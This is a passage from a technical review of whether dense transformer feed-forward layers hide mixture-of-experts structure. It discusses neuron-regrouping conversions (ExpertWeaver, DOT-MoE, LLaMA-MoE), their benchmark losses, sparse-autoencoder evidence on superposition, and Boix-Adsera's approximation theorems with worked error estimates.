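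From the profiles they compute how much a neuron's average activation varies between tasks, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. They count a neuron as specialised if this ratio exceeds 0.6. If r is the share of specialised neurons in a layer, the shared expert receives a fraction

α = 0.7 − 0.5r

of all the layer's neurons, so between 20% and 70%. The neurons with the highest average activation fill the shared expert, and balanced k-means sorts the rest by their profiles into routed experts of equal size. The default is to divide the layer into 64 units. A layer in which half of the neurons are specialised gets α = 0.45, which means 29 units in the shared expert and 35 routed experts. The first and last layers get larger shared experts than the middle layers, where neurons are more specialised.

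The router needs no training. Its weight vector for each expert is the average of the gate vectors (the rows of G) of the neurons in that expert, so an expert's score is the average of its neurons' gate inputs before Swish. This takes little compute, but the score is crude because positive and negative inputs cancel. Gate inputs of 5 and −5 average to 0, although Swish leaves the first almost unchanged and brings the second close to 0.

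The profiles also average over whole examples, while a router chooses experts for each token. A neuron that responds to numbers and another that responds to verbs could have the same profile without ever being active on the same token. The clustering therefore groups neurons that are useful for the same tasks, but these neurons may not be active together.

Zhao and colleagues tested ExpertWeaver without retraining and with 25% of the neurons skipped, so 48 of the 64 units ran for each token. In the example layer, 29 of those 48 would be shared, and the router would choose the other 19 from the remaining 35. Even this mild sparsity caused considerable losses. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 60.4 for LLaMA3-8B and from 75.2 to 67.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, LLaMA3-8B fell from 65.3 to 47.0, where guessing would give 25.

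These losses are evidence against large groups. When Zhao and colleagues skipped half of the neurons individually in their preliminary experiment, each model lost less than 5 points on the same benchmarks. Some of the difference comes from the router, which used only averaged gate vectors. But if the important neurons came in blocks that matched the 64 units, grouping them should have lowered scores much less.

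Methods that permanently delete parts of the model are another useful baseline because they involve no routing. On LLaMA3-8B, the better of two such methods scored 48.2, 12 points below ExpertWeaver. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 65.0, only two points below. So in the Qwen model, choosing experts for each token was hardly better than permanently deleting a well-chosen quarter.

CMoE (Pei et al., 2025) also converts models without training. It clusters neurons by their activations, builds its router by calculation, and splits every layer into shared and routed experts in the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' test on LLaMA3-8B with 25% of neurons skipped, CMoE scored 57.2, about three points below ExpertWeaver.

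### Learning the groups while the weights stay frozen

These losses could mean that good groups don't exist or that clustering fails to find them. In *DOT-MoE*, Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026) try to rule out the second explanation by learning the groups. They freeze the dense model's weights and train only a linear router and the assignment of neurons to experts.

The assignment starts as a table of scores, one for each neuron-expert pair. A standard algorithm rescales the table until every neuron's entries add up to 1 and every expert's add up to 128, the number of neurons it can hold. A rounding step then gives each neuron to a single expert. Rounding has no useful derivative, so training uses the rounded assignment to compute the output and the unrounded one to compute the gradients. The sparse model is trained both to predict text well and to match the original model's output probabilities.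 For LLaMA-3-8B, this took less than three hours on eight GPUs.

Judging groups of neurons by their effect on the model's output tests the regrouping claim better than clustering does. Clustering by input weights or activations ignores the neurons' output vectors. In single-layer tests on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, Bamba and colleagues found that older grouping methods gave squared errors 2 to 41 times as large as those of their own method.

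With half of the feed-forward neurons active, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six benchmarks fell from 80.6 to 72.3. With a quarter active, it fell to 63.3, and LLaMA-3-8B's average fell from 79.4 to 59.8. Guessing would average 37.5 on these benchmarks, so LLaMA-3-8B lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Most of these papers report retained performance as a percentage of the original score, which makes such losses look smaller than they are.

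Even so, choosing experts for each input does help. DISP-LLM, which removes the same parts of the model for every input, scored 66.7 on Qwen2.5-7B and 52.7 on LLaMA-3-8B with slightly more active parameters. DOT-MoE scored roughly 6 points higher with half the neurons active and 7 points higher with a quarter, though the two methods also differ in what they cut. This is evidence that SwiGLU layers trained without a router have input-dependent structure, but it falls far short of showing that a quarter of the groups works nearly as well as the whole layer.

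Bamba and colleagues varied the number of experts in Qwen2.5-7B between 16 and 256. Smaller experts did better up to a point, after which shrinking them further helped little. We would expect this if the important neurons form small or overlapping sets that large experts can't match closely.

Models trained as mixtures of experts show something similar. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines two of them, OLMoE and OpenMoE, and finds that they specialise by subject through which neurons are selected within the experts. During training, the ranking of neurons kept changing even while the routing between experts hardly changed. If expert boundaries are a poor guide to specialisation even in models trained with them, it isn't surprising that a dense model's neurons don't divide cleanly into experts.

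### What retraining does to the claim

Most conversion work aims to produce a good sparse model, so developers usually keep training the model after the split. But this extra training makes the result weaker evidence about the original layer.

The evidence weakens quickly in the results from Bamba and colleagues. Every converted model in the table uses a quarter of its feed-forward neurons, and each score is an average over the same six benchmarks.

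| Model | Dense | CMoE, weights frozen | DOT-MoE, weights frozen | CMoE after 1.2 billion tokens | DOT-MoE after 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 76.6 | 44.5 | 61.5 | 51.7 | 66.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 79.4 | 41.8 | 59.8 | 64.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 | 40.3 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 67.2 |

Before retraining, CMoE's models do little better than guessing, and DOT-MoE leads by 18 and 23 points in the two newer models. After retraining on 1.2 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to pretrain the originals, the lead is about 3 points in both. The small gap after retraining therefore understates how much the two groupings differ in faithfulness to the dense layer. In LLaMA-2-7B the lead stayed large, but CMoE's developers reported its retrained score, so the training may not have been comparable.

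With enough training, it may not matter whether the initial groups are meaningful. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-MoE*, split the layers of LLaMA-2-7B into 8 or 16 experts and report that the conversion significantly reduced performance. They compared random groups, clusters of neurons with similar input weights, and two schemes that let experts share neurons. Random groups gave the best results once training was under way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the other splits introduce a bias that makes recovery harder. They stopped training the clustered version after 15 billion tokens because it was far behind, so we don't know how well it would have performed with more training.

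They then trained the random version for 200 billion tokens. With 4 of 16 experts active, it averaged 57.7 on their benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the best dense model of similar active size that they tested. In the deeper layers, its experts had also come to prefer different kinds of text. Training must have created nearly all of this specialisation, because each expert began as a random sample of 688 of the dense layer's neurons, and samples that large would all contain much the same mix.

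Zhao and colleagues split Qwen2.5-7B into 62 routed and 2 shared experts of equal size, with 14 of the routed ones active, and also retrained the model for 200 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the dense original. It also trailed the dense Qwen2.5-1.5B, which averaged 65.2 with fewer than half as many active parameters but far more training. On MMLU, the split model scored 45.6, down from the original's 74.1.

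Their second conversion, of the older model OLMo-7B, looks more successful by its average score, 58.9 against 60.8 for the original, but that average is a poor measure of how well the split preserved the original, because the retrained model is good at different things. Its MMLU score rose from 30.7 to 45.0, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 77.1 to 61.2. Splitting a layer can't add knowledge, so the gain on MMLU must come from the new training data.

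The early part of retraining is more informative than the end. Over roughly the first 20 billion tokens, the neuron groups from Zhao and colleagues had consistently lower training loss than the random split from *LLaMA-MoE*. Groups based on gate patterns therefore preserve more of the dense model than random ones. This supports a modest version of the regrouping claim, that neurons tend somewhat to work together but don't form separate experts.

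In *Learn To be Efficient*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2024) depart furthest from testing the original model, because they aim to make it sparser. They cluster neurons into groups of 32 by their input weights, then train the model and its routers together, penalizing the routers' scores so that the model uses fewer groups. A second term in the loss pushes each score away from a threshold of 0.5 to make the routers' choices clear-cut. Finally, they fix the routers and train the model to work without the groups that the routers leave out. In their tests on GPT-2 Medium, random groups did worse than either kind of informed group, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. The much smaller groups may explain this, since a group of 32 neurons can be distinctive in a way that a random group of several hundred can't.

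For comparison, Zheng and colleagues replaced LLaMA-7B's Swish functions with ReLU, fine-tuned the model, and applied MoEfication with ground-truth selection. They allowed a small loss of quality on three text-generation tasks and measured how much computation each method could save. MoEfication saved 13% on summarising news articles and missed the quality target on the other two tasks. Replacing Swish was probably part of the problem, because a LLaMA model already adapted to ReLU met all three targets. With that model, MoEfication saved 31% of the computation on news summaries and 39% on restaurant descriptions, but only 8% on predicting Wikipedia text. The model trained to be sparse saved 45% on the Wikipedia text.

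## Are the inputs to a layer built from few features?

Regrouping a layer's own neurons preserves only part of what the layer does, but the imitation claim allows experts with new weights. Boix-Adsera expects that experts that can imitate the layer exist because he assumes that each vector entering it combines a few directions from a large, fixed collection. A router could then identify which directions are present in a vector and run only the experts for those directions.

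Boix-Adsera calls an input distribution (m, k)-dictionary-sparse if there is a dictionary of m vectors v₁, …, v_m such that every x is a weighted sum of at most k of them. Any distribution meets this condition with k = d, because d independent vectors span all d dimensions, so the assumption restricts the inputs meaningfully only if k is much smaller than d. He also assumes that the dictionary vectors are nearly orthogonal, so that the projections of x onto its k active directions add up to almost x. He acknowledges that real activations are only approximately sparse, which adds an error term that he leaves out of his theorems for simplicity.

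### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The assumption comes from interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside a network represent. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain this. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Many directions can fit because random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 (1/√2304). The overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are present at once.

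A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. Its encoder turns x into a list z of m numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Vz + c

E has one row per feature, the columns of V are the dictionary vectors, and e and c are learned constants. Usually m is much larger than d. In a top-k SAE, σ keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE instead keeps each score that is above its feature's learned threshold, so the number of active features varies between tokens. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖², plus a penalty on the non-zero entries of z if σ doesn't limit their number.

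For example, take d = 3 and a dictionary of four vectors: v₁ = (1, 1, 1), v₂ = (1, −1, −1), v₃ = (−1, 1, −1) and v₄ = (−1, −1, 1). Four directions can't all be orthogonal in three dimensions, and any two of these have a cosine of −1/3. Let x = 3v₁ + 2v₂ = (5, 1, 1). Suppose the rows of E are the dictionary vectors divided by 4, every entry of e is 1.25, and c is zero. The four scores are then 3, 2, 0 and 0. With k = 2, the encoder keeps the first two, and the decoder returns 3v₁ + 2v₂, which equals x.

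The constant 1.25 cancels the effect of the overlaps only when the coefficients add up to 5. For 4v₁ + 2v₂, which is (6, 2, 2), the scores are 3.75, 1.75, −0.25 and −0.25. The encoder still picks the right two directions, but their coefficients are slightly wrong, so the decoder returns (5.5, 2, 2).

### Encoders and routers

A router only needs to pick the right directions. The linear router described earlier computes softmax(β · topk(Rx)), while a top-k encoder computes topk(Ex + e). Both multiply x by a matrix with one row per candidate and keep the k highest scores. In the example, a router with R = E would also choose candidates 1 and 2, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order. Boix-Adsera argues from this similarity that linear routing with β = 0 can find the active directions whenever an SAE's encoder can.

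Unlike the simple router, an encoder can add a different constant to each feature's score. An encoder also outputs how strongly each feature is present, whereas a router with β = 0 gives every chosen expert the same weight. This second difference matters less because each expert receives x and can compute that strength from it.

A more serious question is whether one matrix multiplication can find the right features when many directions overlap. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with a slower greedy search that used the same dictionary and the same number of features per token. The search reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%, so the simple encoder loses little, at least when the dictionary was trained with such an encoder.

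*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* builds the SAE as a mixture of experts. In a Switch SAE, a router sends each vector to one of several small top-k SAEs, so only a fraction of the encoder has to run. On vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Switch SAEs were less accurate than a top-k SAE with the same total number of features. With the same amount of computation, Switch SAEs with 2 to 8 experts held more features and were more accurate than a top-k SAE. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and one reader pointed out that the released code seemed to compute every expert and then discard the unused ones.

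Switch SAEs did particularly well when few features were active per vector, which suggests that the features most useful for reconstructing a vector tend to belong to the same cluster. If so, experts with several neurons could each handle a cluster. But features that are common everywhere don't fit into one cluster, so if only one expert is active at a time, every expert has to learn them separately. A reader suggested keeping one expert always on, as MoE layers do with shared experts.

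### How much a few features explain

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activation vectors from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In their main comparison, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance of these vectors with about 160 features active per token. That number is 0.2% of the SAE's features and about 7% of the number of dimensions in the vectors.

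To judge the 85%, we need to know how well the same method would do on vectors without sparse structure. Suppose x is Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, and the dictionary consists of 73,728 random directions. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the 160 directions with the highest scores would explain about 40% of the variance. With so many directions available, some will point roughly the same way as any given vector. Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others, which can help an SAE explain more of the variance even if the activations aren't sparse. The 85% is therefore evidence of structure, but weaker evidence of sparsity than it first appears.

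Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while finding few of the true features. They generated vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active in each vector, and trained four types of SAE on them. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one found 3 of the 3,200. The calculation above gives just over 60% for random directions and pure noise at these sizes, so these three SAEs did little better than chance. The fourth type, the top-k SAE, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

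They then trained SAEs on real activations while holding some of the weights at or near random values. The table gives their main results. Interpretability measures how well a written description of a feature predicts where it is active. Sparse probing measures how well individual features match known concepts, and causal editing measures whether changing features changes the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

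| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are close, but the partly random SAE leaves 21% of the variance unexplained instead of 15%, which is 40% more error. The mildest restriction also leaves considerable room for learning, because a dictionary vector that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that direction. Even so, high scores on these measures don't show that an SAE has found the features that the model uses.

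This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the features, and therefore the experts built on them. It matters less for the approximation, which only needs some dictionary in which the inputs are sparse. A router can use a few directions that reconstruct x well, even if they aren't the true features.

These measurements also don't quite match the assumption. Korznikov and colleagues, like most researchers who train SAEs, used the vector that passes from one block to the next. A feed-forward layer receives this vector after attention has added its output and a normalisation step has rescaled it. In Gemma and LLaMA models, normalisation divides the whole vector by one number and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight. A sum of k directions therefore becomes a sum of k rescaled directions, which is just as sparse. Attention, however, may add further features.

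### What the dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error of SAEs seemed to level off above zero as the SAEs got larger. They suspected that activations contain some denser component, such as Gaussian noise. If the unexplained part of x consisted only of rare features, a large enough dictionary would capture it.

Engels and colleagues examined the error, mainly in two Gemma 2 models. They found that a single linear map from x could predict between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variance, with lower values for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features. They called the rest the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features per token fixed, the size of the nonlinear error stayed about constant while the dictionary grew by several orders of magnitude. It shrank when more features were active.

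The nonlinear error doesn't seem to consist of features the SAE has yet to learn. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were harder to describe. Adding either part back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Larger dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the error is concentrated in particular contexts.

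These results directly cast doubt on the approximation. An MoE layer could handle much of the linear part with a shared expert, much as Engels and colleagues suggest running a small dense channel alongside an SAE's sparse features. But adding more routed experts may not remove the nonlinear part unless more of them run per token. The damage may still be smaller than the SAE's error suggests, because experts receive the original x, not the SAE's reconstruction, and the layer's output may hardly depend on the part that the dictionary misses.

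Features that are active on most tokens are easier to handle than noise spread over hundreds of directions. Each feature is one direction, so it takes up only one of the k places or a small part of a shared expert, while the noise would need hundreds of places on every token. A few always-active features would barely affect the approximation, though they may be hard to name.

### Dictionaries that change with size and starting point

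Different SAEs can reconstruct the same activations well using different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether larger dictionaries approach a single correct list of features, one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

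Leask and colleagues added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of these features reduced the reconstruction error, which shows that the smaller SAEs were missing information. Others increased the error because the smaller SAEs already represented the same information, so the combined SAEs counted it twice.

Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this using coloured shapes. A small SAE might learn three colours and three shapes, which makes six features, two of them active for each input. A larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and need only one active feature for each input. Training favours the larger set because it is sparser, although it contains no new information. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. It split an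 "Einstein" feature into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

For a mixture of experts, this means that the inputs don't determine how many experts a layer contains or what each one does. Six experts with two active and nine experts with one active could describe the same layer equally well. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, also found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights can learn different features. So researchers who find an expert for some concept can't assume that another equally good approximation would contain it.

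A larger dictionary can help the approximation, because each input then needs fewer active features (a smaller k). If the dictionary had one entry for every possible input, k would be 1, so how impressive a small k is depends on the size of the dictionary.

### Sparse features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether sparse features depend on training the model. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For each version they trained SAEs with 32 active features per token. They then had a language model describe when a feature was active and use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

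In many settings, the SAEs for random transformers scored similarly to those for trained ones on both reconstruction and descriptions. The gap was wider in the smallest models and narrower in the largest. In a different control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh Gaussian vector for every token instead of its usual embedding. The descriptions were then close to useless, and the SAEs explained far less of the variance.

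One possible explanation is that the sparse structure is already in the text. If x = Dz, where D is a matrix of directions and z is mostly zeros, then multiplying x by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same features active. A random network also applies non-linear functions, and Heap and colleagues found signs in toy experiments that these can make the data sparser. They leave open which effect explains their results.

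The description scores did not reflect one difference between the features of random and trained transformers. Most features in random transformers responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, whereas those in trained transformers responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. This fits the idea that features become more abstract in later layers of trained transformers.

These results are consistent with Boix-Adsera's assumption, because inputs can be sparse whether or not training made them so, and the contrast with Gaussian embeddings supports it. But if the inputs to a random transformer's layers are also sparse, the same argument implies that those layers contain hidden experts too, so finding experts in a trained model would not show that training created them. Interpretations of features are also weaker, because a feature with a convincing description may reflect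 only the structure of the text.

A test of the layer's computation does separate trained from random transformers. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used one SAE for a feed-forward layer's inputs and another for its outputs, then calculated how much a small change in each input feature changes each output feature. The matrix of these derivatives, the Jacobian, was sparser in trained transformers than in random ones. Training the SAEs to make the Jacobian even sparser also worked much better in trained transformers. Training a transformer therefore seems to affect how a layer connects its features, not just which features reach it.

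### Blocks in the inputs of Llama-2-7B

In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) looked for a simpler structure without using an SAE. Their theory assumes that the coordinates of the input vectors fall into blocks and that each token mainly uses one block, with noise in the others. To check this in a real model, they recorded the input vectors to the feed-forward layers of Llama-2-7B as it processed Wikipedia text.

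Sun and colleagues first removed small entries with TEAL, the method from *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024). TEAL picks a threshold so that a chosen share of a layer's entries falls below it, and sets those entries to zero. They used shares of 0%, 40% and 70%. They then grouped coordinates that behave similarly across tokens into 20 blocks, and assigned each token to the block in which its entries ranked highest on average. They reordered the coordinates and tokens so that each block lined up with its own tokens, and plotted the ranks of the entries. The plots show brighter squares along the diagonal. The pattern is clearest in early layers and after heavy pruning, and also appears in Llama-3.1-8B.

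The procedure would produce some of this pattern from any data, because it sorts the tokens by the same quantity it then plots. With independent noise in 4,096 coordinates, the diagonal squares would have an average rank around the 54th percentile, against about the 50th elsewhere, a barely visible difference. Correlated coordinates would make the squares much brighter, even if the vectors were Gaussian and not sparse. A comparison with Gaussian vectors that have the same correlations would show whether correlations alone explain the pattern, but Sun and colleagues don't describe one. They also fixed the number of blocks at 20 in advance and report no measure of how distinct the blocks are.

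Their blocks are clearest at 70% pruning, but by their own account TEAL reaches only 40% to 50% across a whole model. They also report similar patterns in the inputs to the gate matrix, but this adds little, because the gate and value matrices in a SwiGLU layer receive the same vector and any differences come only from the pruning. The plots are consistent with different tokens using different parts of the input, but they are weak evidence that 20 experts could each work with one part.

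### Sparse inputs and sparse neurons

A layer can have sparse inputs without sparse neuron activations, and vice versa. The toy layer's only two inputs, p and q, are sparse in a dictionary of just those two vectors, since each input uses only one of them, but each input activates three of the four neurons.

Neurons can also be sparsely active when the inputs are not built from few features. Suppose the first coordinate of x is always 1 and the others are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Let each neuron's input vector b have −2 as its first entry, and let the remaining entries form a vector of length 1. Then b·x is normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, so each ReLU neuron is active on only 2.3% of tokens. This is about as sparse as T5, although no small set of directions can reconstruct the noise.

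If few of a layer's neurons are active, a router may be able to select them, as in *Deja Vu*. If the inputs are sparse, new experts may be able to imitate the layer even when most of its neurons are active, as the two new single-neuron experts did in the toy example. We therefore can't judge Boix-Adsera's assumption by counting active neurons, whether there are thousands, as in modern SwiGLU layers, or few, as in T5. Sparse inputs don't guarantee a good imitation, because a layer may combine its k active features in ways that k small experts can't reproduce.

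## From sparse inputs to sparse experts: the theorems

Boix-Adsera proves two theorems about how a layer's inputs affect what sparse experts can do. If every input combines a few nearly orthogonal directions, a few one-neuron experts can reproduce any linear map. If the inputs are Gaussian noise, an MoE layer with too few active neurons can't reproduce even the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Neither theorem describes a real feed-forward layer, so their support for the hypothesis depends on how closely real layers match their assumptions.

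### One neuron for each feature

Suppose that every input x has length at most 1 and lies in the span of k of the m dictionary vectors. Let v̂ᵢ be the i-th dictionary vector scaled to length 1, and let the target be a linear map f(x) = Ax. Boix-Adsera gives each dictionary vector an expert with a single linear neuron:

Eᵢ(x) = k · (v̂ᵢ·x) · Av̂ᵢ

The neuron measures how much of direction i is present in x, then outputs that amount of whatever A does to the direction. For each input, a selector activates the k experts whose directions span x and gives each one the weight 1/k, which cancels the factor k. If we number the active directions from 1 to k, the layer's output is

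MoE(x) = A · [(v̂₁·x)v̂₁ + … + (v̂ₖ·x)v̂ₖ].

When the directions are orthogonal, the sum in brackets is exactly x and the output is exactly Ax. Otherwise the sum is slightly off. Boix-Adsera calls a dictionary (γ, k)-orthogonal if, for every set of k directions and every x in their span, the sum differs from x by a vector of length at most γ‖x‖. Multiplying by A stretches this difference by at most ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. Therefore

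‖MoE(x) − Ax‖ ≤ γ‖A‖,

which completes the proof. His definition of approximation uses the squared error, for which this argument gives γ²‖A‖².

The small dictionary used earlier to explain SAEs shows how overlap between directions causes error. Its vectors v₁ = (1, 1, 1) and v₂ = (1, −1, −1) have a cosine of −1/3, and the input was x = 3v₁ + 2v₂ = (5, 1, 1). If the target is the identity, the two experts together output about (3.3, 1.3, 1.3) instead of x, an error one third the length of x. With two active directions, the relative error always equals the absolute value of their cosine.

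To illustrate the possible saving, Boix-Adsera considers inputs that have a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, with every position equally likely. The dictionary consists of the d coordinate directions, and k = 1. An MoE layer with d one-neuron experts, one active at a time, reproduces the identity exactly. A dense layer needs at least d neurons to do the same, because its outputs are combinations of the columns of its output matrix and have to span all d dimensions. With only n neurons, its average squared error is at least 1 − n/d.

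This example is as favourable to experts as possible. Its dictionary has one entry for every possible input, so the MoE layer is a lookup table. For inputs with k active features, the same comparison reduces the number of active neurons by a factor of d/k. That factor would be about 14 (2,304/160) for the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The comparison also leaves out the router, which can use more compute than such small experts save.

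### Overlaps add up

Boix-Adsera expects γ to be on the order of 1/√d, the typical cosine between two random directions, and concludes that the error should vanish as d grows. This holds if k stays fixed, but his remark leaves out that the error also grows with k, because every active direction overlaps with all the others.

For a typical set of k random directions, the largest relative error over all inputs in their span is about 2√(k/d) + k/d. If the coefficients are independent of the overlaps, the average squared relative error is about (k − 1)/d. The table gives both errors for several sizes. These calculations are not in Boix-Adsera's paper.

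| Dimensions (d) | Active directions (k) | Largest relative error | Average squared relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.27 | 1.5% |
| 1,024 | 64 | 0.56 | 6.2% |
| 2,304 | 160 | 0.60 | 6.9% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.27 | 1.5% |

If k grows in proportion to d, the error does not shrink in larger models. The theorem's γ is also larger than the third column suggests, because it must cover the worst set of k directions in the dictionary, not just a typical one. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.18, so γ is at least that large even for k = 2. The average error is more relevant to the hypothesis, which concerns the expected error over real inputs. An average error of 6% is tolerable for some purposes, but it isn't negligible when the aim is to explain nearly all of a layer's output.

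A better dictionary can't reduce the average overlap much. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives Welch's lower bound on the similarity between vectors in a dictionary that has more vectors than dimensions. For 10,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the average squared cosine between different vectors must be at least 0.00088. For random directions, the average is about 0.00098, so the best possible dictionary would reduce it by only about 10%.

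However, only the overlaps between directions that are active together affect the output. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) recommends measuring overlap with the Babel function, which adds up the overlaps between one vector and k others, instead of using only the largest overlap between any two. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this measure to SAEs trained on vision models. One type of SAE, which picks its features one at a time, learned a dictionary with more overlap, but the features it activated together overlapped little. The theorem's condition, which covers every set of k directions, is therefore stricter than necessary. Boix-Adsera doesn't measure γ for any real dictionary.

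Real inputs add a second source of error, the part of x that the dictionary misses. The SAE for Gemma left 15% of the variance unexplained. If its directions overlapped like random ones and the target map stretched all directions equally, the theorem's experts would miss about a fifth of the output's variance, roughly 15 percentage points from the dictionary and 6 from the overlaps. Trained experts could do better because they don't have to use the dictionary vectors as their weights, so this estimate is not a limit on all MoE layers.

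### The selector

The theorem assumes a selector that always activates the right experts, but it gives no way to compute that selector. Boix-Adsera addresses this by pointing to the similarity between SAE encoders and linear routers.

A linear router's accuracy also depends on k. Suppose x contains k of 10,000 random directions in d = 1,024 dimensions, all with equal strength, and the router scores each direction by its dot product with x. An absent direction should score zero, but its overlaps with the k active ones give it a random score with a standard deviation of √(k/d). For k = 4 this is 0.06, and the router makes almost no mistakes. For k = 64 it is 0.25, and some of the nearly 10,000 absent directions score almost as high as the active ones. By a rough calculation, about 11 of the 64 places would go to the wrong experts. These experts are still partly useful because their directions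 overlap with x, but the theorem's error bound no longer applies.

Slower methods can find the right directions in harder cases. They solve an optimisation problem for each vector to find the sparsest combination that reproduces it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that, with suitably random measurements, such methods succeed once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k·ln(m/k). For k = 64 and m = 10,000, k·ln(m/k) is about 320, well below 1,024, although the exact threshold depends on the constant.

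SAE encoders replace this search with a single pass, which is less accurate. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites a proof from *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that SAEs can't achieve optimal recovery because their encoders are too simple. The 2024 paper calls the shortfall an amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every vector.

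The practical importance of this gap is less clear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* compared SAEs with slower methods on artificial data with 50 to 200 features, of which 3 to 10 were active. The SAEs recovered the features much less well, even with plenty of dimensions. Giving a slower solver an SAE's dictionary didn't close the gap, but letting the solver learn its own dictionary did, so the main problem was the dictionary the SAE had learned. This is consistent with Engels and colleagues' result on real activations, where greedy search did only slightly better than the encoder.

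The theorem requires one dictionary in which the inputs are sparse, the active directions are nearly orthogonal, and a linear router can identify them. Researchers have evidence for each condition separately but have not shown that one dictionary meets all three. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries meet the usual conditions for recovering a unique sparse code, such as the restricted isometry property, which limits the same quantity as Boix-Adsera's γ.

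### Why Gaussian inputs are hard

Boix-Adsera's second theorem concerns inputs that are Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction. It states that for some constants c and c′, no MoE layer can reproduce the identity with an average squared error below c′ if

k·d_exp < d/2 and mᵏ ≤ e^(cd).

The first condition limits the number of active neurons, and the second limits how many sets of experts the router can choose from. The router may use any rule to choose a set, but it has to give the chosen experts equal weight.

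In the region of inputs that the router sends to one particular set of experts, the layer acts like a dense layer with k·d_exp neurons, so its output depends on at most k·d_exp directions of x. The output contains no information about the remaining directions beyond the fact that x belongs to this region. Since more than half the directions remain, the error should be large.

This argument would fail if the region were so thin that x hardly varied in the remaining directions. But with Gaussian inputs, thin regions are very improbable. The chance that one coordinate lies within a hundredth of a standard deviation of a given value is less than 1%, and the chance that j coordinates all do so is less than 0.01ʲ. With only about mᵏ possible sets of experts, most inputs fall in regions that are too probable to be thin in more than about k·ln m directions. The average squared error is therefore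 at least

(c″/d) · (d − k·d_exp − C·k·ln m)

for constants c″ and C. Boix-Adsera takes the key step from a lemma that he proved with Rigollet for a different purpose.

Dictionary-sparse inputs avoid this obstacle because each region can be low-dimensional without being improbable. When the router picks the k directions that span x, the region lies in a k-dimensional subspace, so k neurons can capture every direction in which x varies.

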